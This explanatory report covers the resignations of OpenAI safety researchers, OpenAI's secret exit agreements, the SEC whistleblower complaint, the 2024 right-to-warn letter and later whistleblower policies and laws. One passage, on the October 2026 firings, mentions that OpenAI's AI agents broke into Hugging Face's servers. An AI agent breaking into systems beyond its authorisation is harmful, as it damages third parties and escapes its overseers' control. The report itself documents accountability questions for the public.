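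OpenAI presented the change as a merger of the team with its wider research division. Aaron Holmes reported in The Information that several AI safety experts saw some sense in the merger, because a separate safety group can create an "us-versus-them dynamic" with the people building the models. Holmes thought critics still had good reason for doubt. The new structure seemed to give Altman more direct power, and the safety committee OpenAI announced that month consisted of half its board, including Altman. The argument for a merger would also be more convincing if OpenAI had said how much compute the researchers would have in their new posts.

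John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the alignment work, then left for Anthropic, a rival company, that August. He wrote in his leaving note that a lack of support for alignment research was not his reason for going, and that OpenAI's leaders had been very committed to investing in it. Leike, who had joined Anthropic in May, had described OpenAI's support for the work in nearly opposite terms. Conditions may have improved after Leike left, or Schulman may have been more polite. Neither man gave figures, so their statements alone can't settle the question.

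### What other leavers added

Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023 received at least as much attention as Leike's from OpenAI, but Hinton did not complain about his employer or reveal anything about it. He told the New York Times that AI might flood the internet with false material and eventually become more intelligent than people, a warning that carried weight because of his scientific standing. When some readers took this as criticism of Google, he wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could discuss the dangers without considering the effect on the company, which he said had acted very responsibly.

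Suchir Balaji helped collect and organise the internet text that OpenAI used to train its models. He left in August 2024 and told the New York Times that October that the company's use of copyrighted material broke the law. In an essay on his website, he argued that ChatGPT competes with the sites whose text it was trained on, which counts against a defence of fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. OpenAI replied that fair use protected what it did.

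Balaji could describe the data collection at first hand, but the public already knew that OpenAI trained its models on text from the internet. His main claim was a legal argument that an outsider could have made. American courts have since issued mixed rulings on it. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for Anthropic and Meta on whether training on books was fair use, although one of them held that Anthropic's library of pirated copies was a separate matter.

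In November 2024, lawyers for the New York Times, which was suing OpenAI, named Balaji in a court filing as someone likely to have relevant documents. He died later that month. The San Francisco medical examiner ruled his death a suicide, a finding his parents dispute.

In October 2024, Miles Brundage announced that he was leaving OpenAI, where he was senior adviser on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. He wrote that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading company, nor the world was ready for AGI, and he did not expect OpenAI's leaders to find this controversial. He also disclosed that OpenAI was breaking up his AGI Readiness team and that its limits on what he could publish had "become too much" for him. Brundage thought it reasonable for a company to have some limits of this kind, though some critics read his remark as a sign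 that OpenAI was suppressing his work.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on the same team, left a few weeks later and published her farewell note to colleagues. She wrote that the changes of the past year had unsettled her. She reminded colleagues that their mission was not simply to "build AGI", and asked them to consider seriously that OpenAI's current approach to safety might not be enough for much more powerful systems. She confirmed that the AGI Readiness team had ended but did not allege any specific failure.

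Steven Adler left in November 2024, after four years in safety roles, but did not announce it until January 2025. He wrote on X that the pace of AI development terrified him and that no lab had a solution to alignment. He objected to a race between companies in which even a careful developer feels pressure to keep up with a careless one. In a New York Times essay in October 2025, he wrote that his team had found in 2021 that a text adventure game running on OpenAI's technology was producing sexual stories, some of them involving children. Reporters had covered the game's problems at the time, so the incident was already public.

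### What a resignation is worth as evidence

People who resign give up their salary, often a large amount of unvested stock, and their influence over the work that worries them. Few would do this over a concern they had invented, so a resignation is good evidence that the speaker is sincere, though much weaker evidence that the speaker is right. Some people also give up less than others by resigning. A well-known researcher can find another job quickly, as Leike did, and a new employer that competes on its reputation for safety may benefit from the researcher's criticism of the old one.

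Jones had sent Microsoft's board copies of his letters and a link to his pictures, but Leike attached no evidence to his statement. Publishing internal budgets would probably have broken his duty of confidentiality, and OpenAI's exit agreements made disclosure even harder for anyone leaving. As with the vague complaint about Fernhill, readers can't tell from the phrase "shiny products" whether Leike was withholding information.

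By Kahn's count, OpenAI had lost at least six safety researchers in recent months besides Leike and Sutskever. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, told the news site Vox that he "gradually lost trust" in the company's leaders. So many departures suggest a serious loss of confidence among the people closest to the work, but their number adds only a little evidence because the researchers' judgments were not independent. They were colleagues who talked to each other and shared many of the same views. Employees who were satisfied with OpenAI's approach to safety also had less reason to say so publicly.

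Even a vague resignation statement can lead others to better evidence. Leike's remark about compute was brief, but within days reporters had found people who could describe the refused requests and name the managers involved.

### Twelve former employees go to court

In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file an amicus brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. An amicus brief lets people outside a case offer the court information or arguments. Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, was suing the company for abandoning its mission as a nonprofit. The twelve included Adler, Campbell, Kokotajlo and William Saunders, who had worked on the Superalignment team. According to The Decoder, they argued that nonprofit control was more than symbolic and had been a critical condition of their working there.

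The brief included a three-page declaration by Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Markov called Altman "a person of low integrity" and said Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew of the company's exit agreements. Markov also described OpenAI's charter, which commits it to developing AGI for the benefit of all, as a "smoke screen" for attracting idealistic employees.

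The allegation about the exit agreements is the most specific claim in these statements. It concerns what one man knew and what he told his staff, both of which can be checked against documents. The remark about the charter is Markov's opinion of the company's motives.

Markov worked for a competitor, but he told Goldman that a large fraction of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. OpenAI didn't respond directly to his allegations about Altman. It said that its nonprofit would remain, that its mission would stay the same, and that it was only turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must consider the public good as well as profit. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control of that company.

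Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to accept the brief. She wrote that it contained factual assertions and did not help her with the legal questions she had to decide at that stage. As a result, nobody cross-examined Markov about his declaration. Campbell did testify in the same lawsuit a year later (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

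## Contracts as evidence: OpenAI's exit agreements and the SEC complaint

When Markov accused Altman of lying about OpenAI's exit agreements, the text of one was already public. Kelsey Piper, a reporter for Vox, described the terms on 17 May 2024, the day of Leike's posts, and published key documents on 22 May. The documents show that OpenAI asked people who left to promise never to criticise the company, and to keep that promise secret.

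### What a leaver had to sign

OpenAI paid its staff partly in units, which gave them a share of the company's future profits. Aestas, a holding company, administered the units under OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023). In the standard arrangement, a quarter of an employee's grant vested, or was earned, on the first anniversary, and the rest vested in monthly instalments over the next three years. Most people would expect to keep units that had vested.

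Section 7.5(c), on page 51, made this conditional. Anyone who left had sixty days to sign a "general release of claims", which ordinarily means a promise not to sue over anything that has happened so far. If they didn't sign, OpenAI would cancel all of their units, including the vested ones. The release had to be "in form and substance acceptable to the Company", so OpenAI could add other promises to it. An employee who read the section carefully on joining would have expected to give up the right to sue, but the section didn't mention criticism of the company.

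The other promises came with the resignation paperwork. The 2024 version (OpenAI, 2024) has a short letter and a release of 25 numbered paragraphs. The letter repeats the sixty-day limit, but under paragraph 24 the release expires if the departing employee does not sign it within seven days. Vox saw the same deadline in two cases. Someone who took a month to find a lawyer would have needed OpenAI to issue a new release before the sixty days ran out.

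A person who signed the 2024 release accepted these terms, among others:

- Under paragraph 14, the leaver could not make "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements about OpenAI to anyone, in a manner reasonably calculated to harm its reputation. Nothing in the paragraph exempts true statements, and it has no end date.
- Under paragraph 10, the leaver had to keep the terms of the release confidential "now and forever". The main exceptions were a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family, and the leaver was liable if any of them told someone else.
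- Under paragraph 12, the leaver needed written consent from OpenAI's chief operating officer to disclose confidential information, which included the company's policies, staffing and "philosophies".
- Under paragraph 11, OpenAI could take back the leaver's equity after proving a breach, and charge the leaver for its lawyers.

Companies often offer people who leave severance pay they would not otherwise receive in return for agreeing to a non-disparagement clause. In paragraph 1 of its exit agreement, OpenAI offered departing employees only the equity units they had already earned. According to Business Insider, Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

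OpenAI could also put pressure on former staff by excluding them from sales of their units. They couldn't sell units on a stock market, and in practice had to wait for sales that the company organised or approved. Under section 7.9 of the Aestas agreement, OpenAI decided who could take part. Vox reported that the company had threatened to exclude people, so even someone who kept their units might have been unable to sell them.

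### Daniel Kokotajlo refuses

Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024. *OpenAI Exodus* quotes him as saying he left because he had lost confidence that the company "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". He decided not to sign the release.

He wrote in comments on an internet forum that the equity he was giving up was hard to value but probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He later told the New York Times it was worth about $1.7 million.

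Reporters often use "NDA" for two different contracts, which Kokotajlo's case helps to distinguish. The confidentiality agreement he signed when he joined OpenAI still applied after he left, so he couldn't reveal the company's secrets whether or not he signed the exit release. By refusing to sign the release, he remained free to say he thought the company was reckless and to tell people what it had asked him to sign. A colleague who signed would have kept the equity but lost both freedoms.

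| | Kokotajlo, who refused | A colleague who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Could reveal OpenAI's confidential information? | No | No |
| Could publicly criticise OpenAI? | Yes | No |
| Could tell the public about the exit terms? | Yes | No |
| Kept vested units under the 2023 contract? | Only by signing within sixty days | Yes, unless OpenAI proved a breach |

The secrecy term made the practice very hard to discover because people who had signed could not describe it without risking their equity. The public therefore had to learn of it from someone who had refused to sign or someone willing to leak the documents.

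Kokotajlo believed he was giving up the money, but OpenAI had not yet cancelled his units when it changed its policy on 23 May. He had left in April, so his sixty days to sign had not run out. His refusal to sign is good evidence of how seriously he took the threat, but not that OpenAI would have carried it out.

### What Altman knew

Altman replied on X on 18 May, the day after Vox's first story. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, a post on the technology blog Pixel Envy, includes his full statement. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that the provision should not have been in any of its documents. He took responsibility for it, but said he "did not know this was happening".

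Four days later, Vox published the Aestas agreement of 10 April 2023. Altman had signed it as chief executive, thirteen months before he denied knowing about the provision.

Altman's signature proves that he formally approved a contract that let OpenAI cancel vested units, but not that he read page 51. Chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers have prepared, and section 7.5(c) doesn't mention criticism. He could have known that departing employees had to sign a release without knowing that it included a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. But his denial also covered the threat to equity, which is in the document he signed.

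The evidence about Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, is harder to explain away. In a leaked message, he told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. He apologized, according to Vox's report as quoted by the blogger Hasnain: "The fact that it went this long before the catch is on me." But Kwon had signed the 2024 resignation letter as general counsel. The short letter tells the leaver in one plain sentence to sign a release within sixty days "in order to retain such Units". Kwon may have meant that nobody had thought about how harsh the provision was, but it is difficult to believe that the company's top lawyer had never noticed it.

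Markov's declaration adds a little to this. According to Futurism, he described an all-staff meeting at which Altman denied knowing about the clause, shortly before Vox published the signed contract. Markov is a witness to what Altman told employees, but he seems to have inferred what Altman knew from the same public signature. The public evidence shows that Altman should have known about the clause and had every opportunity to find out, but it does not prove that he lied.

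### How OpenAI released its former staff

On 23 May 2024, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed the release. Kokotajlo could therefore keep his. Quartz reported that the company also told reporters it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and release former staff from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. OpenAI did not say how many people had one.

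The secrecy term caused trouble even after the release. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes an account from a former employee who received the company's message and realised they were still bound not to acknowledge that the old promise had existed. They could criticise OpenAI but felt unable to tell anyone that this freedom was new. They asked the HR department for permission and received it. They acknowledged that they might be unusually cautious and didn't know whether others were staying quiet for the same reason.

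*OpenAI Fallout*, a survey of that month's reporting, also raised doubts about whether the company had reached everyone. In July, OpenAI sent a second message and updated its documents. By then, lawyers had complained to the SEC about the contracts, so outside pressure may have contributed to the later changes, although OpenAI had promised in May to change its exit paperwork.

Five senators, led by Brian Schatz, wrote to OpenAI that month. Their letter, posted on a U.S. Senate website, asked about non-disparagement clauses and the company's power to exclude former staff from share sales. According to NDTV (2024), Kwon replied on 31 July that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual. On share sales, he repeated that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, which did not answer the question. He could have cited the policy CNBC reported in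 June, that OpenAI would let former employees sell on the same terms as current ones.

### The complaint that nobody outside has read

In June 2024, the law firm Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto filed a formal complaint about OpenAI with the SEC on behalf of "one or more" anonymous current or former employees. The complaint and the contracts attached to it are not public. The firm's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) says that it had to keep the details confidential to protect the investigation.

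On 1 July, the firm's Stephen Kohn sent Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, a seven-page letter, now public, urging action on the complaint. Senator Chuck Grassley's office gave reporters a copy, and the Washington Post published the story on 13 July as *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* (2024). The headline makes the allegation sound broader than it was, because the letter concerned what staff could tell regulators, chiefly the SEC.

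Kohn alleged four violations. The release Vox published allows a partial check of these allegations, though it may differ from the contracts he gave the SEC.

| What Kohn alleged | Terms in the 2024 release that support it | Terms that count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-disparagement clauses had no exemption for reporting securities violations to the SEC | Paragraph 14 covers statements to "any third party" and does not name the SEC | Paragraph 5 lets leavers give information to any state or federal agency |
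| Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities | Paragraph 12 requires written consent and has no exception for regulators | Paragraph 5, as above |
| Staff had to keep agreements secret even when those agreements broke securities law | Paragraph 10 keeps the terms secret for life | Paragraph 10 exempts some disclosures, including those that the law requires |
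| Staff had to waive the awards that Congress created for whistleblowers | Paragraph 5 waives money from claims that an agency pursues for the leaver | Paragraph 20 waives only money from OpenAI, and the SEC pays its awards from its own fund |

Paragraph 5 is a serious problem for the first two allegations, at least as they apply to this document. A departing employee who read the whole release would have seen that it preserved the right to give information to government agencies, including but not limited to those that deal with job discrimination and labour relations.

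Kohn's complaint may still be right about OpenAI's other contracts. Paragraph 12 of the release leaves the confidentiality agreement that employees signed on joining "unaffected." If that agreement required consent and had no exception for regulators, the protection in paragraph 5 might not have applied to it. Kohn also told the Post that OpenAI's agreements threatened employees with criminal prosecution under trade secret law if they reported violations to the government. The 2024 release contains no such threat, so if the claim is accurate, the threat must have been in a different contract.

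The allegation about awards has the best support. When whistleblowers' information leads the SEC to collect more than $1 million in a case, the SEC pays them 10% to 30% of the money. Congress set up these payments because reporting an employer can end a career. Under paragraph 5, departing employees waived any right to "monetary or other recovery" from certain agency proceedings. OpenAI could argue that the waiver covered only compensation for an employee's own claims, such as unpaid wages, and not an SEC award. But an employee with a week to decide might easily have concluded that reporting the company would earn them nothing.

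The 2024 release therefore proves the lifelong promise, the secrecy and the threat to equity. The claim that OpenAI's contracts illegally restricted reports to the SEC is still an allegation. Anonymous people made it through a lawyer who represents whistleblowers for a living, and they say documents they gave the SEC prove it.

### Why a contract can break the rule by itself

The allegations rest mainly on SEC Rule 21F-17(a), which the agency adopted in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act. The rule forbids "any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report breaks the rule.

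Because the rule is about impeding people, the SEC doesn't have to find an employee who stayed silent. Someone who has obeyed a secrecy clause is unlikely to come forward and describe it anyway. The agency can judge the contract by what a reasonable employee would think it forbade.

It did this in 2015, in its first case about such contracts. KBR, an engineering company, made employees who took part in internal investigations sign a statement that they could face discipline for discussing the matter without permission from its lawyers. The SEC knew of no employee who had been kept from contacting the agency by the statement, and of no attempt by KBR to enforce it. It still penalised KBR, even though the company had agreed to change the wording. Kohn cited the case in his letter because OpenAI was also changing its contracts.

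Altman's main public defence was that OpenAI had never used its power to cancel equity. That is a fair answer to the claim that the company took money from its staff, but it is not a defence under Rule 21F-17.

OpenAI was a private company in 2024, but the SEC's rules also cover private companies, according to Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024). In 2023, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, another private company, $225,000 for separation agreements that made departing employees give up whistleblower awards, according to Legal Dive. The investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million that year over confidentiality terms that made no exception for reports to the SEC. Investors valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion in early 2024, so even the larger fine would have cost it little. Kohn asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for every improper agreement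 and to make it tell all past and current employees of their right to report.

The rule also has limited use for complaints about AI safety. It covers a warning about a dangerous model only if the company may have broken securities law, for example by misleading investors about the danger.

### Grassley's questions and OpenAI's answers

Grassley, an Iowa Republican who had campaigned against restrictive secrecy agreements for more than a decade, took up the complaint in Congress. His staff spoke to OpenAI on 19 and 29 July and asked for its employment agreements. On 1 August, Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman to ask whether OpenAI had removed the restrictive terms and how many SEC investigations it had faced since the start of 2023. He also requested copies of the new versions, and asked for a response within two weeks.

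Grassley also asked how many employees had requested OpenAI's permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether the company had agreed. If staff needed consent, as Kohn alleged, OpenAI might have records of their requests. A dated refusal would give Congress a specific incident to investigate, beyond the wording of the contracts. If there were no requests, that could mean nobody had anything to report, nobody dared to ask, or employees ignored the rule. No such count appears to have become public.

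OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois responded that the company's whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency, and that OpenAI had voided the non-disparagement terms in May and had since updated its documents. Altman repeated much of this on X the same day. Grassley's office said OpenAI had not yet handed over the agreements the office had requested, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024), a reprint of a Washington Post story.

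Bourgeois's answer relied on a policy, but the complaint was about contracts. An employee could have a handbook that allowed reports to regulators and a signed agreement that seemed to forbid them. A week later, lawmakers asked OpenAI which would take precedence if the two conflicted. In their letter, published by the U.S. Senate (2024), they also asked how many reports had reached the company's "Integrity Line", an anonymous channel for staff that OpenAI had introduced in March 2024. By Kwon's account, the exit terms went back to 2019, so employees would have been without the channel for most of the time the terms were in use.

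The SEC has never publicly confirmed that it opened an investigation. Kohn told the Post in July 2024 that the agency had responded to the complaint, but he didn't describe the response. Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024) reports that an SEC representative refused to discuss whether a complaint existed. As of December 2026, there is no public record of a penalty against OpenAI over its contracts. The agency usually keeps investigations confidential and may close one without announcing it, so its silence is weak evidence about whether the complaint was sound.

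In May 2026, ten state attorneys general raised a separate concern with the SEC about Altman's personal investments in companies that do business with OpenAI. They urged the agency to examine OpenAI's filings carefully when the company sells shares to the public, as Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026) reported.

### A hidden practice, shown on paper

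OpenAI wrote the terms of its exit agreements, used them for years and concealed them by making the people who signed promise not to reveal them. Readers can check this in the contract itself, without relying on Kokotajlo's memory or Piper's sources. OpenAI never disputed that the documents were genuine, and it dropped the terms within a week of the first story. By contrast, Leike's complaint about computing power, made the same day as that story, had no figure attached to it for almost two years.

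The agreements do not amount to a concealed incident. OpenAI is not known to have cancelled any departing employee's vested units, and Rule 21F-17 protects reports to a financial regulator, so violating it would not break a safety or security rule. The threat of losing vested units arguably did harm each time it pushed someone into signing, but the harm was to that person's freedom to speak. The contracts contain nothing about how an OpenAI model behaved, what tests it failed or who broke into the company's systems.

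The disclosure of OpenAI's exit agreements in May 2024 changed how outsiders should interpret the silence of former staff. Until then, a reader might have assumed that people who left without complaint had nothing to complain about. The disclosure made that assumption much weaker, though whether the contracts explain why insiders named so few incidents is a separate question. The right-to-warn letter, signed by thirteen people that June, included an end to non-disparagement clauses among its demands.

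Kohn's clients also suspected that the contracts might have kept employees from disclosing more serious problems. Kohn (2024) wrote in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* that his clients' complaint asked the SEC to investigate the "underlying issues or misconduct that employees may have been intimidated from disclosing". He did not publicly identify any such misconduct.

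## The right-to-warn letter of June 2024

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI promised not to cancel former employees' vested units, thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking AI companies to let staff speak freely about risk. Eleven of the signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind.

Seven of the letter's thirteen signatories gave their names. Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, who had earlier worked at Anthropic, was still at Google DeepMind. Of the six who signed anonymously, four still worked at OpenAI and two had left.

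The four signatories then working at OpenAI all signed anonymously. This is consistent with the signatories' statement that some of them feared retaliation, but it prevents readers from finding out how close those four were to the decisions that worried them.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both pioneers of neural networks, endorsed the letter, as did Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. Their support showed that leading researchers took the risks seriously. None of them worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so they couldn't confirm what the staff had seen there.

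### The signatories' argument

The signatories argued in five steps:

1. AI companies know much more than outsiders about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how serious the various risks are.
2. They have weak duties to share this knowledge with governments and none to share it with the public, and they have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight.
3. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, current and former employees are among the few people who can hold them to account.
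4. Broad confidentiality agreements stop those employees from raising concerns with anyone except the company itself.
5. Ordinary whistleblower law doesn't solve the problem, because it focuses on illegal activity and many of the risks are not yet regulated.

The letter's points about the law were largely right in June 2024, when even President Biden's executive order had no item for accidents or break-ins. Its claim about confidentiality agreements was too broad, at least for OpenAI's 2024 exit release, which let signers give information to government agencies. But that right helps little if the danger is legal and no agency is responsible for handling it.

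The signatories didn't trust companies to volunteer information, yet their solution relied on voluntary promises from the same companies. OpenAI's promise of computing power for the Superalignment team shows that companies may not keep such promises. Still, an employee whose company had publicly promised not to punish critics could at least quote the promise if the company broke it.

### The four principles

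The signatories asked each company to commit to four principles:

1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, or punish such criticism by interfering with vested benefits.
2. It will provide a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former employees to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism and let current and former employees take concerns to any of those bodies or to the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
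4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Because the requested channel would have to be "verifiably" anonymous, employees would need some way to check that the company could not identify them, beyond the company's own assurance.

The fourth principle asks the most of a company, because it protects people who reveal confidential information. In return, the signatories accepted that once a company has an adequate anonymous process for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, employees should use it first and may go public if it fails. Where no such process exists, they may go public immediately. In both cases they should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

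Suppose an employee at Fernhill, an invented company, knows that a former contractor copied the model's weights. The principle of open criticism would let the employee tell a reporter that Fernhill neglects security. Describing the theft would probably reveal confidential information, so the employee would have to try the anonymous process first, if Fernhill had a good one. If that failed, the employee could tell the public about the theft, and Fernhill would have promised not to retaliate.

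The signatories didn't say who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. After three weeks without a reply, an employee might conclude that the board was ignoring their report, while the board thought it was still investigating.

A company could also raise the serious objection that the principle lets one mistaken employee publish a secret that a rival or a hostile government could use. The condition partly answers this, because a company could prevent most such disclosures by building a process that its staff trusted.

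### What the letter leaves out

The signatories did not allege that any company had released a dangerous model, skipped a test or hidden an accident. They named no models, and they named companies only beside their signatures. They came closest to a factual allegation when they wrote that they feared retaliation "given the history of such cases across the industry", but they gave no example.

Press coverage could make the letter sound more specific than it was. TIME reported that the signatories alleged companies were "prioritizing financial gains while avoiding oversight". In the letter, they wrote that companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, which is a claim about motive rather than conduct.

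The letter is therefore mostly about process. Its complaint about contracts concerned a practice that had been concealed, but Vox had already published OpenAI's exit terms.

A critic could say that the letter is too vague to act on, because a regulator can't investigate a general lack of accountability and a company can praise open debate without changing anything. The critic might add that thirteen insiders could surely have found one example they were free to describe.

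The best reply to a critic who wants examples is that the signatories were asking for a safe way to make disclosures and did not claim to be making one. Their confidentiality agreements would have covered many such examples. The signatories also came from two companies, so Kumar and Nanda could hardly vouch for an event inside OpenAI.

The letter is weak evidence that anything had gone wrong, though this reply is right about its purpose. Employees would benefit from a safe channel even at a company with a spotless record. At least one signatory, Kokotajlo, did have an example. He told a newspaper the same day about a test of GPT-4 in India.

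### How the companies responded

OpenAI's spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, told the New York Times that the company was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest A.I. systems". She agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and said OpenAI would keep talking to governments and other groups. In the statement as TIME quoted it, she neither accepted nor rejected the four principles. Google DeepMind had made no public comment and didn't respond to TIME.

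OpenAI had already moved towards some of what the signatories wanted by dropping most of its non-disparagement terms and opening its anonymous Integrity Line. But reports made through the line went to the company, and the signatories wanted a process that also reached regulators and an independent organisation.

Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who represented the group for free, told the New York Times that employees are "an important line of safety defense". He said that defense would be lost if they couldn't speak without retribution.

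### Company policies since the letter

No leading AI company appears to have adopted all four principles, but companies and lawmakers have acted on parts of them. For AI staff, the most important feature of a measure is whether it covers dangers that don't involve breaking the law.

| Measure | Latest known status | Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? | Who can receive a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
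| OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy | Public since October 2024, expanded in January 2026 | Yes | The company or a public authority |
| Anthropic's noncompliance policy | Public since December 2025 | Yes, if it breaches Anthropic's own scaling policy | The company |
| Google DeepMind's policy | Unpublished in January 2026 | Outsiders can't tell | Outsiders can't tell |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Yes, if the danger is catastrophic | The company or certain public officials |
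| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | In a Senate committee in July 2026 | Yes, if the danger is "substantial and specific" | A supervisor, a regulator, law enforcement or Congress |
| EU AI Office channel | Open since November 2025 | No, though EU law regulates some serious AI risks | The AI Office |

OpenAI was the first frontier company to publish its whistleblowing policy, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that advises AI insiders. The policy grew from three pages in 2024 to thirteen after the January 2026 revision.

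In the new version, OpenAI (2026) gives "AI Safety Concerns" their own category, which includes any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include gaps in red-teaming, weak protection against misuse and failure to follow the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for severe risks. Staff can raise these concerns anonymously, and can take them to an outside authority, such as a regulator or Congress, without telling OpenAI first.

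The policy still offers less than the signatories requested. Outside the European Union, it covers people who work for OpenAI but doesn't mention former employees, who made up seven of the letter's eleven OpenAI signatories. Reports made through the Integrity Line go to the Compliance team, which decides whether to pass a safety concern to senior leaders or a board committee. OpenAI says it can't use the line's metadata to identify anyone, but the policy doesn't explain how an employee could check this.

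OpenAI also distinguishes its review of a safety concern from a formal investigation. The review is meant to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. An employee who reports a dangerous launch might therefore learn only that senior managers already knew about the danger and accepted it.

AIWI judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. But AIWI found no appeals process, and it was unsure how independent the Compliance team was from executives or whether employees could go to court to enforce the promise against retaliation.

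OpenAI has not accepted the fourth principle. When it announced the revision, OpenAI (2026) wrote that current and former employees still could not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures the law protects. It cited the technology's importance to national security. The policy also lists "media leaks" of confidential information as an example of misconduct. Only its appendix for the European Union says the law may protect an employee who goes public after an internal report fails.

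Anthropic's policy is narrower. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it tells staff how to report suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing severe risks. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had published nothing comparable by January 2026. Their private policies may be good, but prospective employees can't read them.

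### The firings of October 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken clear policies on sensitive information, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

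Korbak said OpenAI told him the reason was the way he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate a break-in by its AI agents into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of his job.

The opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) gave more of the researchers' account. Balesni said OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said she had opened an executive email by accident and reported it within minutes. Koch, who leads AIWI, and his two co-authors saw the firings as evidence that AI companies can't be left to police themselves.

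METR is the kind of independent organisation that the signatories wanted staff to be able to approach. But Korbak dealt with METR on OpenAI's behalf, not to report the company, so his case doesn't directly test any of the four principles. OpenAI hasn't said publicly what he shared, so outsiders can't tell whether the company punished openness or a real breach of confidentiality. Even so, colleagues who believe his account now have a reason to tell evaluators less.

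### California's SB 53

California has made part of the request for an anonymous channel a legal duty. Under SB 53, large frontier developers must let staff report anonymously and must not retaliate. AIWI's assessment lists further duties, including monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly reports to the company's officers and directors. OpenAI's policy promises an update within 30 days but doesn't mention the other monthly updates or the quarterly reports.

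SB 53 protects some warnings about legal activity, but the threshold is high. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the threshold as a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Employees can also report that a developer has broken SB 53, whatever the size of the danger.

The protection from retaliation applies only to "covered employees", whose work includes dealing with critical safety risks. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments narrowed this group. An engineer in Shane Jones's position would probably fail both tests, because Jones had no part in developing Copilot Designer and his pictures, though unpleasant, did not threaten dozens of lives.

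New York and Illinois have since enacted their own frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress could override all three. A House draft would block state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and a Senate draft would also override them (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The effect on staff would depend on whether the final text exempted the states' whistleblower rules.

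### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, who had questioned OpenAI about its contracts in 2024, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill had five co-sponsors from both parties (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025) and was still in committee in July 2026. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Sayidali and her co-authors considered the best chance of a vote.

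The bill would protect current and former employees, and contractors, who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger involves no breach of law. An employee who suffered retaliation could get the job back and receive double the lost pay and compensation.

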